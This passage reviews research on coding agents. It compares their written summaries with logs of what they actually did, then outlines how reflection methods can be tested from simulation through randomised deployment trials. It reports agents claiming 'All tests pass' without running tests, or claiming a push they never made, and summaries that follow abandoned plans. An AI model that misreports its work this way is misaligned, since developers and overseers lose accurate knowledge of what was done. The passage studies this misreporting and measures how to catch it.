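When a coding agent finishes, it usually writes the developer a summary. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared these summaries with automatic logs of the agents' actions in 5,851 sessions. On average, a summary referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions. A model reconstructing the types of action from the summary alone scored an average F1 of only 0.20.

These figures are less damning than they sound. The typical session had 59 actions and the typical summary made four claims. Because the method matched each claim to at most one action, a summary like that could never cover more than 7% of the log. Even a perfect list of four actions would have scored an F1 of only

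2 × 4 / (4 + 59) ≈ 0.13.

The results mostly confirm that summaries are short. The summaries also differed little when the work was bad. They left out only about 1.6 percentage points more of the agent's actions in sessions where the developer later changed or removed its code.

The unsupported claims are more worrying. One agent wrote "All tests pass" after searching through the test files without running any tests. Another said it had pushed its changes to the shared repository when it had only checked their status. The researchers examined 99 claims by hand and found support in the log for 36. They deliberately included a mix of claims that a model had judged differently, so 36% isn't an estimate for all summaries. But that model had accepted 66 of the same 99 claims, which suggests it would be risky to let a second model decide whether reflection had fixed a problem.

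In the same study, agents dropped an average of 28% of their planned steps. Those that departed further from their plans were no more likely to have their code corrected later (odds ratio 1.00, interval 0.74 to 1.35). A reflection step that treated every departure from the plan as an error would therefore raise many false alarms.

When agents departed from their plans, their summaries tended to resemble the plan more than the log. This is partly a result of how resemblance is measured. If the log contains every planned step in order, anything in the summary that matches the plan also matches the log, so the summary can't score closer to the plan. That doesn't explain why many summaries did resemble the plan more once the agent had abandoned it. An agent that draws lessons from such a summary could reflect on things it never did, so it should work from the log.

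*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions, more than a quarter of which came from one source. Most misunderstandings between developers and agents wasted effort and reduced trust but did no lasting damage. Of the misunderstandings that were visibly resolved, most needed an explicit correction from the developer. The count probably leaves out mistakes that agents fixed before the developer noticed, so it may understate how often agents correct themselves.

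### From simulation to use

A researcher who finds that reflection helps in a simulated shop can first test the result in held-out environments, which neither the model nor the reflection prompt's author has used before. These should include several simulated customers and different shops and products, not just new orders in the same shop. If the advantage over plain retrying disappears there, a real trial isn't worth the risk.

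The next stage is to replay logged cases from real use. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) divides recorded coding sessions into blocks, each containing one message from the developer and everything the agent did before the next message. It also records how the developer responded, for example by continuing, correcting the agent or reverting its work. A researcher could restart the agent just before an action that the developer later reverted, run it with and without reflection, and see which version avoids that action. The researcher would also need blocks where the developer was satisfied, to check whether reflection makes good work worse.

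A replay is fully realistic only until the agent does something different from the original run. If it asks a new question, the log contains no answer, so a simulated developer has to supply one. Replay therefore works best for single decisions, such as whether to delete a file or stop and ask.

The last stage is a randomised trial in limited deployment. For each new task, the harness switches reflection on or off at random. Customers, stock and faults vary, but over many tasks the agent faces much the same mix with reflection as without it. The main experiments on reflection, from Reflexion to VEX², did not include such a trial.

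Rabanser and colleagues recommend that organisations set minimum levels of consistency and safety before an agent leaves a sandbox, with stricter levels for agents that act without human review. A first trial of reflection could allow only actions the shop can reverse, or require a person to approve each purchase. The researcher should measure returns, complaints and staff time, not the agent's own reports of success. The researcher should also count every task under the version it was assigned to, even if the agent stopped before reflecting.

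Such a trial needs a lot of tasks. Suppose 10% of orders normally end in a return, and the researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 8%. The number of orders for each version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.92) / 0.02² ≈ 3,200.

Stored lessons complicate the randomisation. If the agent stores a lesson from one order and reads it during the next, it could still benefit from reflection when reflection is switched off for the second order. To prevent this, the harness has to keep separate memories for the two versions, or the researcher has to assign whole customers or projects to one of them. Sessions in the same project tend to resemble one another, however. The coding sessions came from 205 projects, about 29 sessions each, and the correlations within a project ranged from 0.08 to 0.16 on the study's three main measures. With correlations like these, assigning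 whole projects would require roughly three to five times as many sessions.

Rare, irreversible errors are even harder to study this way. To detect a drop in these errors from 0.3% to 0.15% of orders, the shop would need about 15,600 orders for each version, and the errors would affect some customers. A simulation can create the conditions for these errors in every run, so it remains the better place to test whether reflection prevents them.
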